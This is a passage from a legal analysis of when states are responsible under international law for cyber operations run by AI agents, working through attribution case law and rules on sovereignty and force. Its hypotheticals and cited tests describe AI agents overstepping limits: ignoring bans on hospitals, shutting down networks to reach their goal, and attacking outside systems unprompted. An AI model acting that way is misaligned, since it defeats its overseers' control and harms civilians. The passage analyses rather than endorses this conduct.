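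Pacholska nonetheless suggests that once a state fields fully autonomous weapons, by which she means weapons able to change their own rules of operation, their conduct should be attributed to the state directly. She would do this by reading Article 4 as if it covered "organs or agents", a phrase common in the Commission's commentary. If the state's responsibility instead depended on the commander having acted wrongly, a commander might face discipline or prosecution for an unforeseeable malfunction, even if the weapon had passed its legal review and the commander had used it in conditions like those of its tests.

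She takes the meaning of "agent" from the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion on injuries suffered in the service of the United Nations, in which the Court described an agent of the organisation as "any person through whom it acts". The Court had people in mind, but she sees nothing in the definition that would exclude objects. She presents the idea as a proposal for future law and stresses that the weapon would not acquire legal or moral standing.

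The concern for the commander is reasonable, but addressing it does not require a new kind of organ. Article 4 attributes conduct to the state whether or not anyone is to blame, so a tribunal could hold A responsible for the launch without finding that any officer did wrong. Whether the officer deserves punishment is for criminal and military law, which have their own tests.

### Whether "organ" or "entity" can include a machine

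Other writers think that the existing wording might already cover AI. Jaemin Lee, whose work Gupta summarises, argues that "entity" or "organ" could include an AI system to which a state has delegated authority. Haataja also sees no conceptual difficulty in this, though he treats the software as a tool in his main analysis and raises this possibility only at the end. He argues that giving software its own legal personality would not help a state distance itself from what the software did. If the state had made the software an organ under its own law, Article 4 would apply, and if it had given the software governmental powers, Article 5 would apply. If it had done neither, the software might still depend on the state so completely that international law would regard it as an organ.

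Gupta argues that the articles refer to organs, entities and groups in order to identify the people behind the conduct. He accepts Pacholska's description of her proposal as future law, but objects that she and Haataja offer no legal basis for it beyond its usefulness. Gaeta considers the step unnecessary because the people who deploy the system already connect its conduct to the state.

Gupta's reading fits the current text better. The commentary explains "person or entity" as any natural or legal person, including an office holder, a department or a commission. An AI agent is not a legal person in any country. A department may have no legal personality of its own, but it consists of people. Haataja's argument would be much stronger if A passed a law making its agents legal persons, because Article 4 refers to the state's own law to determine what is an organ. The argument is mainly useful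 as a safeguard against a state that tries to shift the blame to software.

The *Blueprint for Action* from the 2024 summit on military AI, which Gupta quotes, affirms that responsibility can never pass to machines. This does not rule out the organ theory, which would hold the state responsible rather than the software, but it makes states less likely to adopt that theory.

### What happens when the agents disobey

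Suppose A's officers had told the agents not to touch hospitals, and the agents had shut the network down anyway. Article 7 covers conduct "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". Haataja and Gupta both apply those words to the human who ran the system. On their reading, attribution depends on whether the official acted with apparent authority, and it doesn't matter whether the software followed its instructions. If the agents were organs, the words would apply to the agents themselves.

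Agents built on language models can act contrary to their instructions. In tests reported in *Treaty-Following AI*, models broke clear prohibitions in their instructions when these conflicted with what they treated as the main goal. Haataja wrote in 2021 that software could not act contrary to its instructions, though it might act unpredictably, so he thought the issue largely theoretical. His conclusion about state responsibility does not depend on that assumption, because it rests on the official's authority, not on whether the software follows instructions.

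The table compares the two readings in four situations.

| Situation | If Article 7 covers only the people | If the agents are themselves organs |
|---|---|---|
| The unit launches the agents, and they ignore a ban on hospitals | A's conduct under Article 4, because the unit ran the operation | A's conduct under Articles 4 and 7 |
| An officer launches them against orders but for a military purpose | A's conduct under Articles 4 and 7 | The same |
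| An officer uses them to steal money for personal gain | Private conduct in peacetime, but perhaps A's in war under the First Additional Protocol | Unclear |
| Agents kept for maintenance start an attack by themselves | Only the decisions of the people who installed or supervised them | A's conduct if the agents acted in an official capacity |

Version 1 is the situation in the first row, and A loses on either reading.

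The theft is hard to classify. Haataja imagines an official who alters the Stuxnet malware so that it also disrupts a company competing with the official's family business. The motive is private, but the victim would see only official infrastructure, so he thinks the attack would probably appear to carry state authority. If the AI agents were organs, the exception for private conduct would be even harder to apply. It assumes a person who can go off duty, which a military agent running on military servers cannot do.

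In the maintenance case, nobody authorised an operation. Suppose the unit keeps agents on its own network to install security updates. One of them finds signs of an intrusion from State B, traces it back and shuts down B's systems. Gaeta's reasoning does not transfer easily, because it starts with soldiers who launch an attack. B could still attribute to A the decision to install the agents with access to outside networks, or the failure to stop them, but it would then have to find a rule that this decision or failure broke. That rule might well require reasonable care, and A could answer that it took reasonable care.

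If the agents counted as organs, B could attribute the shutdown itself and rely on the rule that prohibits it. B would have to show that the agent acted in an official capacity, for example by using the unit's credentials and servers. Organ status would therefore matter a great deal, but existing law does not clearly give it to AI agents. Boutin's alternative, which treats the machine as an agent acting on the state's instructions, would be less useful than she supposes because, as Gaeta points out, Article 7 does not extend to conduct attributed under Article 8. An AI agent that departed from its instructions would fall under the narrower rules for outsiders who work on a state's behalf.

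Gupta proposes that the injured state rely instead on the duty to prevent harm to other states. He concedes that this is a weaker basis for a claim. A state could plead that it did its best, that nobody could foresee what an opaque system would do, or that events were beyond its control. The duty also usually concerns physical consequences, so it is uncertain whether it covers cyber operations.

### Settling the question by treaty

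*Treaty-Following AI* contains the most developed proposal for making an agent's acts those of its state. It concerns AI agents that follow instructions except where these would break a particular treaty. States could then promise one another that their agents will comply with the treaty. The proposal requires an agent's acts to be clearly attributable to its state. Otherwise, the state might not be responsible when its agent broke the treaty, and a capable agent might reason that the treaty did not bind it because it was neither a party nor acting for one.

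The article rejects a special liability regime, like the one for space objects, because it would take too long to negotiate. It also rejects international legal personality for agents, because this would separate them from the states whose promises they were meant to keep. The article argues instead for leaving agents without any legal personality and treating their acts as attributable to states under the existing rules.

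The Commission requires some human action or omission. The article argues that, because the wording does not require the whole act to be human, a person's part in configuring, prompting or launching an agent could be enough. This would help B in the maintenance case, where a person installed the agents. The reading is possible but generous. The same passage of the commentary cites a 1923 opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice that states can act only through "their agents and representatives", a phrase that did not then refer to software. The article expects its reading to be accepted only if states agree to it or adopt it in practice.

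Three existing rules might then apply. An agent could count as an organ because it depends completely on the state, which supplies its computing power and goals. It could be acting on the instructions or under the control of the state. The state could also acknowledge and adopt the agent's conduct as its own under Article 11, though it is uncertain whether a state can do so in advance. The dependence argument is strongest for a model that runs on the unit's own machines. A unit that rents a commercial model also depends on the provider, which can cut off the agents without A's consent.

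The article's simplest suggestion is an express clause that attributes to each party the conduct of its AI systems. Such special rules take priority over the ILC articles between the states that accept them. The wording would need care, because one version in the article covers any system deployed under a party's "jurisdiction or control", which could make A responsible for a private company's agents merely because the company operates in A. A clause limited to systems that a party's organs deploy, including anything those systems do on their own initiative, would settle the maintenance case without also covering the company's agents.

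Nayak and colleagues have drafted a clause with an exception that could leave B worse off than it is now. Under the clause, a state that authorises an autonomous cyber system is responsible for harm within the limits of its authorisation, whether or not a person chose the target. The state is not responsible if it shows both that its control over the system scored above a threshold and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. The score combines the state's ability to understand, predict and override the system, the time it has to react, and its ability to audit the system afterwards.

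The threshold rises with the probability that a target is civilian. For wholly civilian targets it is 0.98 out of 1, which none of the systems in the study reaches. But the calculation uses the target most likely to be civilian among those the system may choose, and A's unit authorised only a military logistics network. If that network had a one in ten chance of being civilian, the formula would give a threshold of about 0.35, which a carefully run unit could meet. A could then argue that the hospital lay outside the programmed limits. Under Article 7, a state cannot use that excuse when its soldiers exceed their orders.

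## Agents run by a contractor or armed group on a state's behalf

Contractors and volunteer hackers are private parties, so international law does not normally hold State A responsible when they run the agents, as in versions 2 and 3 of the example. To hold A responsible, State B has to prove a connection between A and whoever launched the agents. Article 5 provides one if A's law gave the contractor governmental powers, but few hacking contracts rest on such a law. B will usually have to rely on Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, or Article 11, which covers conduct that a state later adopts as its own.

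### Instructions, direction and control

The International Law Commission's commentary treats instructions, direction and control as alternatives, so B needs to prove only one of them. The one B proves must relate to the conduct that broke the rule. If A hires a company to test its own firewalls and the staff attack B on their own initiative, the contract does not make the attack attributable to A.

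Instructions are easiest to prove when they are in writing. In version 2, A may instruct the contractor, in the contract or in later messages, to copy files from B's logistics network, and the copying then counts as A's conduct. Volunteers rarely have a contract. In February 2022 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, invited volunteers to join an "IT army", and a channel on the messaging service Telegram listed Russian websites to attack. A tribunal could treat such a list as an instruction to anyone who attacks a site on it, though the state would reply that it had only encouraged people. The injured state would have a much weaker case if the volunteers chose the site themselves.

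Direction and control concern a state's part in running the operation. An official who tells the contractor each evening which network to enter next is directing the operation. Courts have rarely needed to separate direction from control, and most of the argument has been about how much control is enough to make the state responsible.

The hospital shutdown is harder to attribute than the copying because A never asked for it. According to the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not normally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. A tribunal would ask whether the unlawful act was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. If the agents shut down the hospital's network because it carried monitoring traffic that would have exposed the copying, the shutdown looks incidental. If they entered the network by mistake and shut it down for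 reasons unconnected with the files, it probably went beyond the task. The tribunal may have to rely on a few lines in the log of 6,000 actions to determine which happened.

B has a stronger case if it can prove that A had effective control of the group. The commentary holds that when a group acts under a state's effective control, its conduct remains attributable to the state even if the group ignored particular instructions. A's order to stay away from hospitals would then not prevent attribution.

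### Adoption after the fact

Article 11 applies when a state "acknowledges and adopts" conduct as its own, even if the state had no part in it at the time. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's 1980 judgment on the US embassy in Tehran. The Court did not attribute the militants' initial seizure of the embassy to Iran. After the seizure, however, Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation, and in a decree of 17 November 1979 he declared that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former Shah. The Court held that this approval turned the continuing occupation into an act of the Iranian state.

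For adoption, the commentary requires the state to identify the conduct and make it its own, in words or by its actions. Mere support or endorsement is not enough. If A's defence minister calls the volunteers in version 3 heroes, A has only endorsed them. If the minister announces that A has struck B's logistics network through its cyber volunteers, A has probably adopted the copying.

That announcement might come within hours, before anyone in A has read the log. It would not clearly cover the hospital shutdown, since A could hardly acknowledge conduct it did not know about. If A learned of the shutdown and still claimed the whole operation, B would have a much stronger argument. A could also adopt the copying and disown the shutdown, because adoption covers only what the state has accepted.

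### Nicaragua and the origin of effective control

The dispute over control began with the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's government in the 1980s with American support. Nicaragua sued the United States, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice had to decide whether the contras' killings, kidnappings and torture counted as acts of the United States.

The Court considered whether the contras were so dependent on the United States that the law should treat them as one of its organs. If so, everything they did in that capacity would count as the conduct of the United States. The evidence showed that American help had been crucial and that, at least for a time, the contras could not have carried out their most significant operations without it. But dependence gives a state only the potential for control, and Nicaragua had not proved that the United States used that potential across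 all the contras' activities.

For violations committed in particular operations, the Court required proof that the United States had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which they occurred. It held that even a decisive part in financing, training and supplying the contras, selecting their targets and planning the whole of their operation was not enough, because the contras could well have committed the alleged abuses without American control.

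The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had also given the contras a manual on guerrilla warfare that advised "neutralising" selected officials such as judges. The Court held that by distributing it the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law, but it did not attribute any resulting violations to the United States. This ruling is a close precedent for cases in which a state writes standing instructions into AI agents and gives the agents to a group.

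The result was different for people the CIA had hired directly, known as "unilaterally controlled Latino assets", who attacked Nicaraguan ports and oil installations. American agents planned, directed and supported these attacks, and the Court attributed them to the United States although no one had proved that American military personnel took a direct part. The contractor in version 2 is in much the same position if A pays it, tells it which network to attack and supervises the attack.

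### Tadić and the looser test

The UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, for crimes against Muslims and Croats. Some of the charges applied only if the conflict was international. The Yugoslav army had formally withdrawn from Bosnia in May 1992, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army that stayed behind was still fighting for Yugoslavia.

In 1999 the Appeals Chamber rejected effective control as the test for organised armed groups. It reasoned that members of such a group follow the group's standards and the authority of its head rather than acting as isolated individuals, so a state that controls the group as a whole need not direct each operation. A state has overall control if it finances, trains or equips the group and also has a role in organising, coordinating or planning its military actions. Providing money and weapons alone is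 not enough.

The Chamber found that Belgrade had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army. That army had inherited its officers and structure from the Yugoslav army, and Belgrade continued to pay the officers and shared the army's military aims.

The Chamber kept a stricter rule for individuals and for groups without a military structure, under which the state had to have given specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards. Much of the later debate about AI leaves out this limit, which matters a great deal in version 3.

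### Why the Court refused overall control

Bosnia relied on Tadić in its case against Serbia over the massacre by Bosnian Serb forces of more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. In its 2007 judgment, the International Court of Justice examined separately each possible link between Serbia and the massacre.

The Court first asked whether the perpetrators were organs of Serbia, then called the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. Belgrade had paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers, but this did not make them Serbian officers, because they took their orders from the Bosnian Serb leadership. The Bosnian Serb forces were also not completely dependent on Belgrade. The two leaderships had differed over strategy, which showed that the Bosnian Serbs had "some qualified, but real, margin of independence". The Court warned that findings of complete dependence must be exceptional,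 but explained that the category is necessary because a state could otherwise escape responsibility by acting through groups whose independence was fictitious.

Under Article 8, the Court held that a state's instructions or effective control must relate to each operation in which violations occurred, not to the group's activities in general. Bosnia argued that the Court should assess control over the whole campaign because genocide consists of many acts spread over time and place. The Court rejected this argument, holding that the rules of attribution do not change with the nature of the wrongful act unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule.

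The Court gave several reasons for declining to follow Tadić. It said the tribunal tried individuals and did not need to settle questions of state responsibility. It added that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, though it took no position on this, and that logic did not require the same test for state responsibility. A state can be involved enough in a war to make it international without being responsible for every act in it. The Court's main objection was that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and overall control stretched the connection between the conduct of a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point".

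The Court then found Bosnia's evidence insufficient. A Dutch report said two Western intelligence services believed the July operations had been coordinated with Belgrade, but it found nothing to suggest that Yugoslav personnel helped prepare the executions. Evidence that President Slobodan Milošević had influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders did not establish control. The Court concluded that, by all indications, members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade.

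### Cassese's defence of overall control

Antonio Cassese, the Yugoslavia tribunal's first president and one of the judges in the Tadić appeal, answered the Court later in 2007 in the *European Journal of International Law*. He argued that the Court had never shown that effective control was customary law, because it cited its own earlier judgment rather than state practice, whereas the Appeals Chamber had surveyed decisions by other courts and tribunals. He accepted a strict test for individuals but thought it unsuitable for organised groups. He also rejected the criticism that the tribunal had gone beyond its task, arguing that humanitarian law had no rule for deciding when an armed group acts for a state, so the judges had to borrow one from the law of state responsibility. In his view, a stricter test would also let states that sponsor terrorist groups avoid responsibility.

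Critics reply that the decisions in the survey do not establish a general rule. One of them, the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Loizidou v. Turkey*, concerned Turkey's control of northern Cyprus. A state that occupies territory with a large army differs from one that helps rebels abroad. In some other cases, the state was responsible because people had acted so much like its officials.

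Cassese had the stronger argument about method, since the Court offered little state practice to support its test. But the Court will probably apply effective control again, because it has done so twice and has considered and rejected the alternative, overall control. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also adopts effective control for cyber operations. Overall control remains the usual test for the separate question of whether a conflict is international, and the International Criminal Court has used it for that purpose.

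### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice for the first time found a state responsible for committing genocide, as AFP reported in *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). It decided by nine votes to six that Myanmar's security forces had acted in 2017 with intent to destroy the Rohingya of northern Rakhine State. These were the state's own forces, so Article 8 was not needed to attribute their conduct to Myanmar. The table of contents of the Court's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has no heading for attribution.

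According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), a guide to the judgment, the Court found that Myanmar broke its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing to restrain civilians who joined some of the attacks. The UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar, in IIMM's *ICJ*, describes them as individuals acting alongside the security forces. In 2007 the Court explained that the duty to prevent is a separate issue only when the acts themselves are not attributable to the state. The finding therefore implies that the civilians' acts were not Myanmar's own conduct, even though they attacked beside its soldiers.

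The Court also did not make such cases easier to prove. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Marko Milanovic notes that the Court reaffirmed the requirement of "fully conclusive" evidence and suggests that the same standard would apply to war crimes.

In another case, Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide for supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. The case might have tested how far arming a group can make a state responsible, but the Court plainly lacked jurisdiction and removed it from its list in May 2025.

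The European Court of Human Rights has been more willing to hold states responsible for groups they support. In July 2025 its Grand Chamber, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, held Russia responsible for violations by separatists in eastern Ukraine, including the downing of flight MH17. The Court did not need to identify who fired the missile, because Russia was responsible for the separatists as well as for its own soldiers. But the case arose from Russia's control of territory that the separatists governed. In that court's case law, "effective control" often means control over an area rather than over a military operation. B could use the ruling by analogy only if A controlled territory through the group, and a contractor with a few servers governs no territory.

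### The state's link to the group, and the group's link to the agents

When AI agents are used, two relationships connect A to the hospital. One is between A and the contractor or volunteers, and the other is between them and the agents. Article 8 applies only to the first, though lawyers can easily treat both as questions of control. The article covers a "person or group of persons". Under the commentary, this includes groups without legal personality, but such groups still consist of people. Boutin's proposal to treat a future machine as acting under a state's direction or control would need a broader reading than the current text supports.

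Whether the agents' acts are part of the group's operation is a simpler question. Gaeta's reasoning about soldiers also applies here. People who launch an attack have carried it out, whatever tools they use. B does not have to show that the contractor effectively controlled each of the 6,000 actions. If it did, A would be safer when the contractor supervised its agents less, and nothing in the Court's reasoning supports that result.

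A may still object that effective control requires somebody to control the operation, and that nobody controlled this one once the agents were running. The objection has some force at supervision level 4, and no international court has ruled on it. The best answer is that control of an operation can consist of choosing the target, the tools, the limits and the moment of launch. A missile strike is still considered controlled even though the army gives up control of the missile in flight.

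A's control over the software can also help to prove that A controlled the contractor's operation. In the Nicaragua judgment, the Court asked about control of "operations", so what A did to the agents is relevant if it shaped that operation. If A's officers regularly type new goals into the same console as the contractor, they are running the agents themselves, and B can rely on Article 4 for the results of those commands. The contractor is then little more than a supplier. If A's officers have a password but never use it, B has proved only that they could have taken control.

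### Supplying the model, the standing instructions or the computers

Without running the operation, A may still provide something that the agents use at every step. A's responsibility has to be assessed separately for each kind of support.

Supplying the model most resembles supplying weapons. The model makes the operation possible and affects how well it goes, but it does not determine that B's logistics network is the target. Under the Nicaragua judgment, equipping a group is not enough to attribute its conduct to the state, and GCSP's experts take the same view of tools for cyber operations. Training the model specifically to break into networks would involve A more closely in the group's methods, much as sending military instructors does, but it would not show that A controlled this intrusion.

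Standing instructions are a harder case. A writes them into the agents once, and they apply to every task, whoever launches it. The Court requires instructions for each operation, and A would argue that its text was general. But that text becomes part of every operation. A contra who read the CIA's manual still decided whether to follow it, while agents usually act on their instructions without anyone in the group making a separate decision.

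The content of the instructions should therefore decide the matter. Suppose A wrote that the agents should disable any network that might raise the alarm, and they disabled the hospital's network for that reason. A specified both the kind of act and when to do it, so B has a good argument that the shutdown followed A's instructions, although A never named the hospital. If A wrote only that the agents should work quietly and finish the task, it specified neither the kind of act nor the circumstances. A tribunal that required a separate instruction for every operation could rely on the 2007 judgment to reject B's argument in both cases.

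A can switch the agents off because it owns the computers. American support for the contras similarly gave the United States the potential to control them, and the Court did not treat that potential as actual control. But if A's officials watch the agents live, approve stages, or halt some operations and let others continue, they are using their power to control the agents, and B can attribute their decisions to A.

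If a group's agents run on A's computers and stop working as soon as A disconnects them, the group depends on A for its main capability. This may still fall short of complete dependence, because the group may choose its own targets, recruit its own members and refuse A's requests, as the Bosnian Serb leaders sometimes did with Belgrade. The case for complete dependence is weaker still if the agents use openly downloadable models, because the group can move its work to rented machines. Complete dependence is more plausible for a front company whose staff, money and targets all come from A's intelligence service.

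### Whether AI calls for the looser test

Zigane argues in a July 2026 article in *Humanitarian Alternatives* that overall control "seems better suited" to state responsibility for AI. In Zigane's view, it has become extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a violation, because people exercise less control over AI weapons, the software is opaque and chains of decision are weakening. It is easier to prove that the state helped to organise, coordinate or plan an armed group's AI-enabled operations. Zigane's example is Hamas, whose AI-enabled weapons, according to the article, came mainly from Iran.

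A state can give a group capable agents and a broad goal, then avoid learning which operations follow. Under the effective control test, that ignorance helps the state escape responsibility. A group that once needed detailed help from foreign officers may need very little once agents can do the planning, so investigators will have fewer conversations between the state and the group to find.

But opacity mostly affects the relationship between the contractor and its agents. B may struggle to explain why the agents shut down the hospital, yet the control tests concern what A's officials said and did with the contractor. The contractor's use of AI does not make contracts, payments and messages between people more opaque. Where these records are missing, a tribunal can draw inferences from circumstantial evidence, which addresses the problem of proof without changing the rule.

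Zigane does not discuss the Court's 2007 objection, which AI makes more serious. Under overall control, A would answer for everything an organised group did within the activity A helped to plan. People can carry out only so many operations, but a group with thousands of agents can launch new ones every hour, against targets A has never heard of. A would be responsible for operations it did not choose, merely because it had funded the group and helped to plan a broader campaign. Supporters can argue that a state accepts this risk when it equips a group with such agents, which is a good reason to impose a duty of care over what the state supplies but does not show that each operation was the state's own act.

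Overall control would also help less than it appears to. The Appeals Chamber justified the test by reasoning that members of an organised group follow its leaders, so a state that controls the leaders also controls the members. AI agents can depart from their instructions, so a state that controls the person who launches them may not control what they do. Agents also reduce the number of people an operation needs. A single volunteer with five hundred agents is still an individual, and under Tadić the state must have given an individual specific instructions for their conduct to be attributed to it. The looser test would therefore not help B against some of the actors whom AI strengthens most.

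Effective control can reach further than Zigane supposes, depending on what counts as one operation. The Nicaragua wording refers to violations committed in the course of an operation that the state controlled. If A directed the intrusion into B's logistics network, and the hospital shutdown happened during that intrusion, A need not have directed the shutdown itself. A would cite Srebrenica, where evidence that Belgrade had coordinated the military attack did not make it responsible for the massacre that followed. But Bosnian Serb commanders made a new decision to kill the prisoners at Srebrenica, whereas the agents shut down the hospital while doing the job that A had ordered, without anyone making a new decision.

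Under this reading of "operation", A must still have chosen something specific, but it cannot disown the steps it did not plan. This is the more promising argument for B, although no court has applied it to AI agents. The Court is unlikely to adopt a looser test for AI on its own, since it refused to adjust the rule even for genocide. States that want a looser test can write one into a treaty.

### Six fact patterns

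The table applies the tests to the hospital shutdown. It assumes that B can prove the facts in the left-hand column and that A did not adopt the shutdown afterwards.

| What State A did | Instructions or effective control | Overall control | Complete dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the contractor to shut down the hospital network | A's conduct | A's conduct if the contractor counts as an organised armed group | Not met by the order alone |
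| Ordered the copying and approved each of the six stages, but did not foresee the shutdown | Probably A's conduct, as part of an operation that A controlled | A's conduct if the contractor counts as an organised armed group | Not met |
| Gave loosely connected volunteers agents with a standing instruction to disable any network that might raise the alarm | Arguably A's conduct if the agents shut down the hospital for that reason | Not met, because the volunteers are not an organised group | Not met |
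| Financed and equipped an organised hacker group and helped to plan its campaign, while the group chose this operation | Not A's conduct | A's conduct | Not met |
| Supplied the model and the computers and did nothing more | Not A's conduct | Not A's conduct | Not met unless the group had no real autonomy |
| Created a front group and decided its membership, budget and targets | A's conduct if B proves control of this operation | A's conduct | A's conduct, without proof of who directed this operation |

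The tests differ most clearly in the fourth row, where A plans a campaign but not the operation. B would probably lose on attribution there before the International Court of Justice. In the second row, the result depends on treating the shutdown as part of the intrusion. A tribunal that examined the shutdown separately would reach the opposite result under the effective control test.

### If the group acted alone

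If the volunteers in version 3 chose the target, launched the agents and had no help from A, the shutdown is not A's conduct under any of the tests, even if the volunteers are A's citizens and acted out of loyalty to it.

A's own conduct may still be unlawful. In the Nicaragua case, the United States was responsible for arming and training the contras, which violated its obligations towards Nicaragua, but not for the contras' abuses. If A gave the volunteers AI agents or server access, B can challenge that assistance without proving that A controlled the shutdown. If A gave them nothing, B has at most a due diligence claim.

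The volunteers have less protection from prosecution than A's soldiers. Members of a state's armed forces have combatant immunity, so an enemy state may not prosecute them merely for lawful acts of war. Hackers who belong to no armed force generally lack that immunity. If B catches the volunteers, it can prosecute them under its own computer crime law even for copying the military files, an act for which it probably could not prosecute uniformed members of A's cyber unit.

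## Whether the state broke a rule, and what follows if it did

If State B proves that the hospital shutdown counts as State A's conduct, it must still show that the conduct broke an obligation State A owed. States at war can lawfully do each other a great deal of harm, and the law generally lets them copy files from an enemy's military network.

State A will reply that nobody meant to shut down a hospital. That reply defeats some claims and is irrelevant to others, because under the ILC articles each rule determines whether fault is required. The International Law Commission did not "lay down any presumption in this regard", according to its commentary, as quoted in Schmitt's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020). State B therefore has to go through the rules one by one.

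The war also affects which rules matter. If A is lawfully defending itself, self-defence excuses what would otherwise violate B's sovereignty or the ban on force, but it does not excuse violations of the law of armed conflict. If A started the war unlawfully, the war itself breaks the ban on force, and B can prove that without relying on the harm to the hospital. The peacetime rules matter more when the harm falls on a state outside the war. Suppose the hospital kept its patient records in a data centre in neutral State C, and the agents disabled that too.

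### Sovereignty

A state can violate another's sovereignty without meaning to. According to Schmitt, the clearest case is physical damage or injury, above a trivial level, on the other state's territory. Under the prevailing view, permanent loss of function also counts, including damage that forces the owner to replace parts. A 2012 cyberattack on the oil company Saudi Aramco affected 35,000 computers, and the company had to replace hard drives. France goes much further and treats any effect that a state produces on French territory by digital means as a breach.

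A state also violates sovereignty if it interferes with a function that only governments perform, such as holding elections or collecting taxes, even if it causes no damage. Schmitt thinks managing a pandemic is such a function. Ordinary hospital care does not fit the category well, because private hospitals provide it in many countries.

The deaths in B are serious enough to count. The result in C depends on how long the damage lasted. If technicians restarted the servers the next morning, the claim in C would be weak on the prevailing view and strong on the French view.

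Writing for EJIL: Talk! in 2026, Tsvetelina van Benthem asks in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* whether that obligation contains any element of intent. She imagines a state's defensive AI model mounting an operation abroad without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Schmitt argues that intent is not required. In his example, a state maps a foreign network, expecting to damage nothing, but damages it anyway. He thinks the state has violated sovereignty, because it makes sense for a state with less control over an operation to bear more of the risk. That settles only whether there was a breach. Attribution in van Benthem's case would be as uncertain as it is for maintenance agents that start an attack by themselves.

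A could also deny that the rule exists. In 2018, the United Kingdom's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that international law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty by cyber means. Schmitt reports that by 2020 France, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Austria and Switzerland had taken the opposite view. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) explains the disagreement as a trade-off, because a binding rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but also restricts its own operations abroad. Most states that have taken a position accept the rule, so B and C should rely on it, but neither should rely on it alone.

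### Non-intervention

The ban on intervention protects matters that each state may decide for itself, such as its political system and foreign policy. A state breaks the ban when it coerces another state on those matters. In 2019 the Dutch government described coercion as compelling a state to act, or refrain from acting, against its will.

Schmitt argues that intervention requires intent, since the intervening state must be trying to take a choice away from another state. He gives the example of a state that secretly steals vaccine research during a pandemic. The laboratories discover the theft and close to check their data, which delays the vaccine. On his reasoning, this is not intervention, because the state wanted only the research.

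The hospital shutdown is similar. State A wanted logistics files, and nobody in the cyber unit was trying to change B's health policy or anything else B was free to decide. The result would have been different if A had shut down the hospital to force B to accept a ceasefire.

### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans force between states but does not specify whether the force must be intentional. Cyber operations that injure people can count as force, and a growing number of states would include operations that stop important systems working without causing physical damage. Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that the effects must also be serious. Deaths in a hospital would probably meet that threshold, but a night's interruption at C's data centre probably would not.

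Most specialists who have studied the question think a state breaks the ban on using force only if it also intends to use force against the state it hits. On this view, a state still breaks the ban if its pilot bombs the wrong building in the enemy state. It does not if its spying software accidentally wipes data, or if a missile it meant for state B lands in state C.

Much of the argument concerns the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which happened because of an outdated map. China complained of a violation of its sovereignty and of diplomatic law but did not expressly invoke the ban on force, which supporters of the intent requirement cite as evidence. Buchan replies that China said the United States had "attacked" its embassy and called this unlawful "[w]hether deliberate or not", while Russia and Iraq spoke of violations of the UN Charter. These statements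 were made in anger at an emergency meeting, and none of them named the ban on force, so the incident proves little for either side.

Recent government statements support Buchan's position more. Australia and New Zealand say that a state may consider the "intended or reasonably expected" effects of a cyber operation when deciding whether it was a use of force, and the African Union refers to "expected" effects. Buchan finds no published national position that makes intent a condition. But governments wrote these passages mainly to explain which effects are grave enough to count as a use of force, and may not have meant to settle how accidents should be treated.

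Buchan holds a state responsible for harm only if the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct and a reasonable state in its position would have foreseen it. If a surveillance drone crashes in a storm that forecasters had predicted, the state is responsible for the damage, but not if the storm was a freak event. Norway instead considers how directly the operation caused the harm, and the United States considers whether the harm was a "proximate" result. Buchan thinks Norway's test leaves out too many knock-on effects and the American test is too vague.

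One of Buchan's hypothetical cases is almost the same as the hospital shutdown. A state sends software to copy data, and the software decides to shut down networks to achieve what it takes to be its objective. Buchan believed that existing technology could not yet do this, but that belief is out of date since the incidents of 2026, in which agents entered outside systems. He concludes that a state should not deploy such a system unless it is reasonably confident about how the system will behave. If the state deploys it without that confidence, he would treat any resulting force as foreseeable.

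Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued more broadly in March 2026 that evidence of what anyone intended may not exist, because an AI system's behaviour may come from a combination of its algorithms, training data and the networks it encounters. He therefore favours judging cyber operations by their effects, causes and foreseeable consequences. He would treat harm as foreseeable if the state's testing, safeguards or supervision were inadequate, or if an enemy used a well-known method of manipulating AI models.

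The view that purpose matters has better support in the judgments of the International Court of Justice than in the Belgrade bombing. Marques relies on the Court's statement in the Nicaragua case that an armed attack depends on "scale and effects", but the Court was distinguishing armed attacks from frontier incidents, not saying that purpose is irrelevant. Later in the same judgment, it had difficulty classifying some cross-border raids, partly because it knew little about their motives. In the Oil Platforms case, it noted the lack of proof that the mine that struck an American-escorted tanker was laid with the specific intention of harming that ship or other American vessels. Both passages concern armed attack, the graver category that permits self-defence, so they do not settle what Article 2(4) requires, but they make it hard to say that the Court looks only at effects. Treating every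 foreseeable accident as a use of force might also make it harder in practice for two governments to treat a malfunction as only a malfunction.

Foreseeability is hard to apply because the answer depends on how a judge describes the harm. When agents move freely between networks, it is easy to foresee that they might damage one of them, but very hard to foresee that they would shut down a particular hospital. Buchan says that almost all the effects of a poorly tested system count as foreseeable and that thorough testing can make an enemy's interference unforeseeable. In practice his test comes close to asking whether the state was careful, although he insists that it is not a negligence test.

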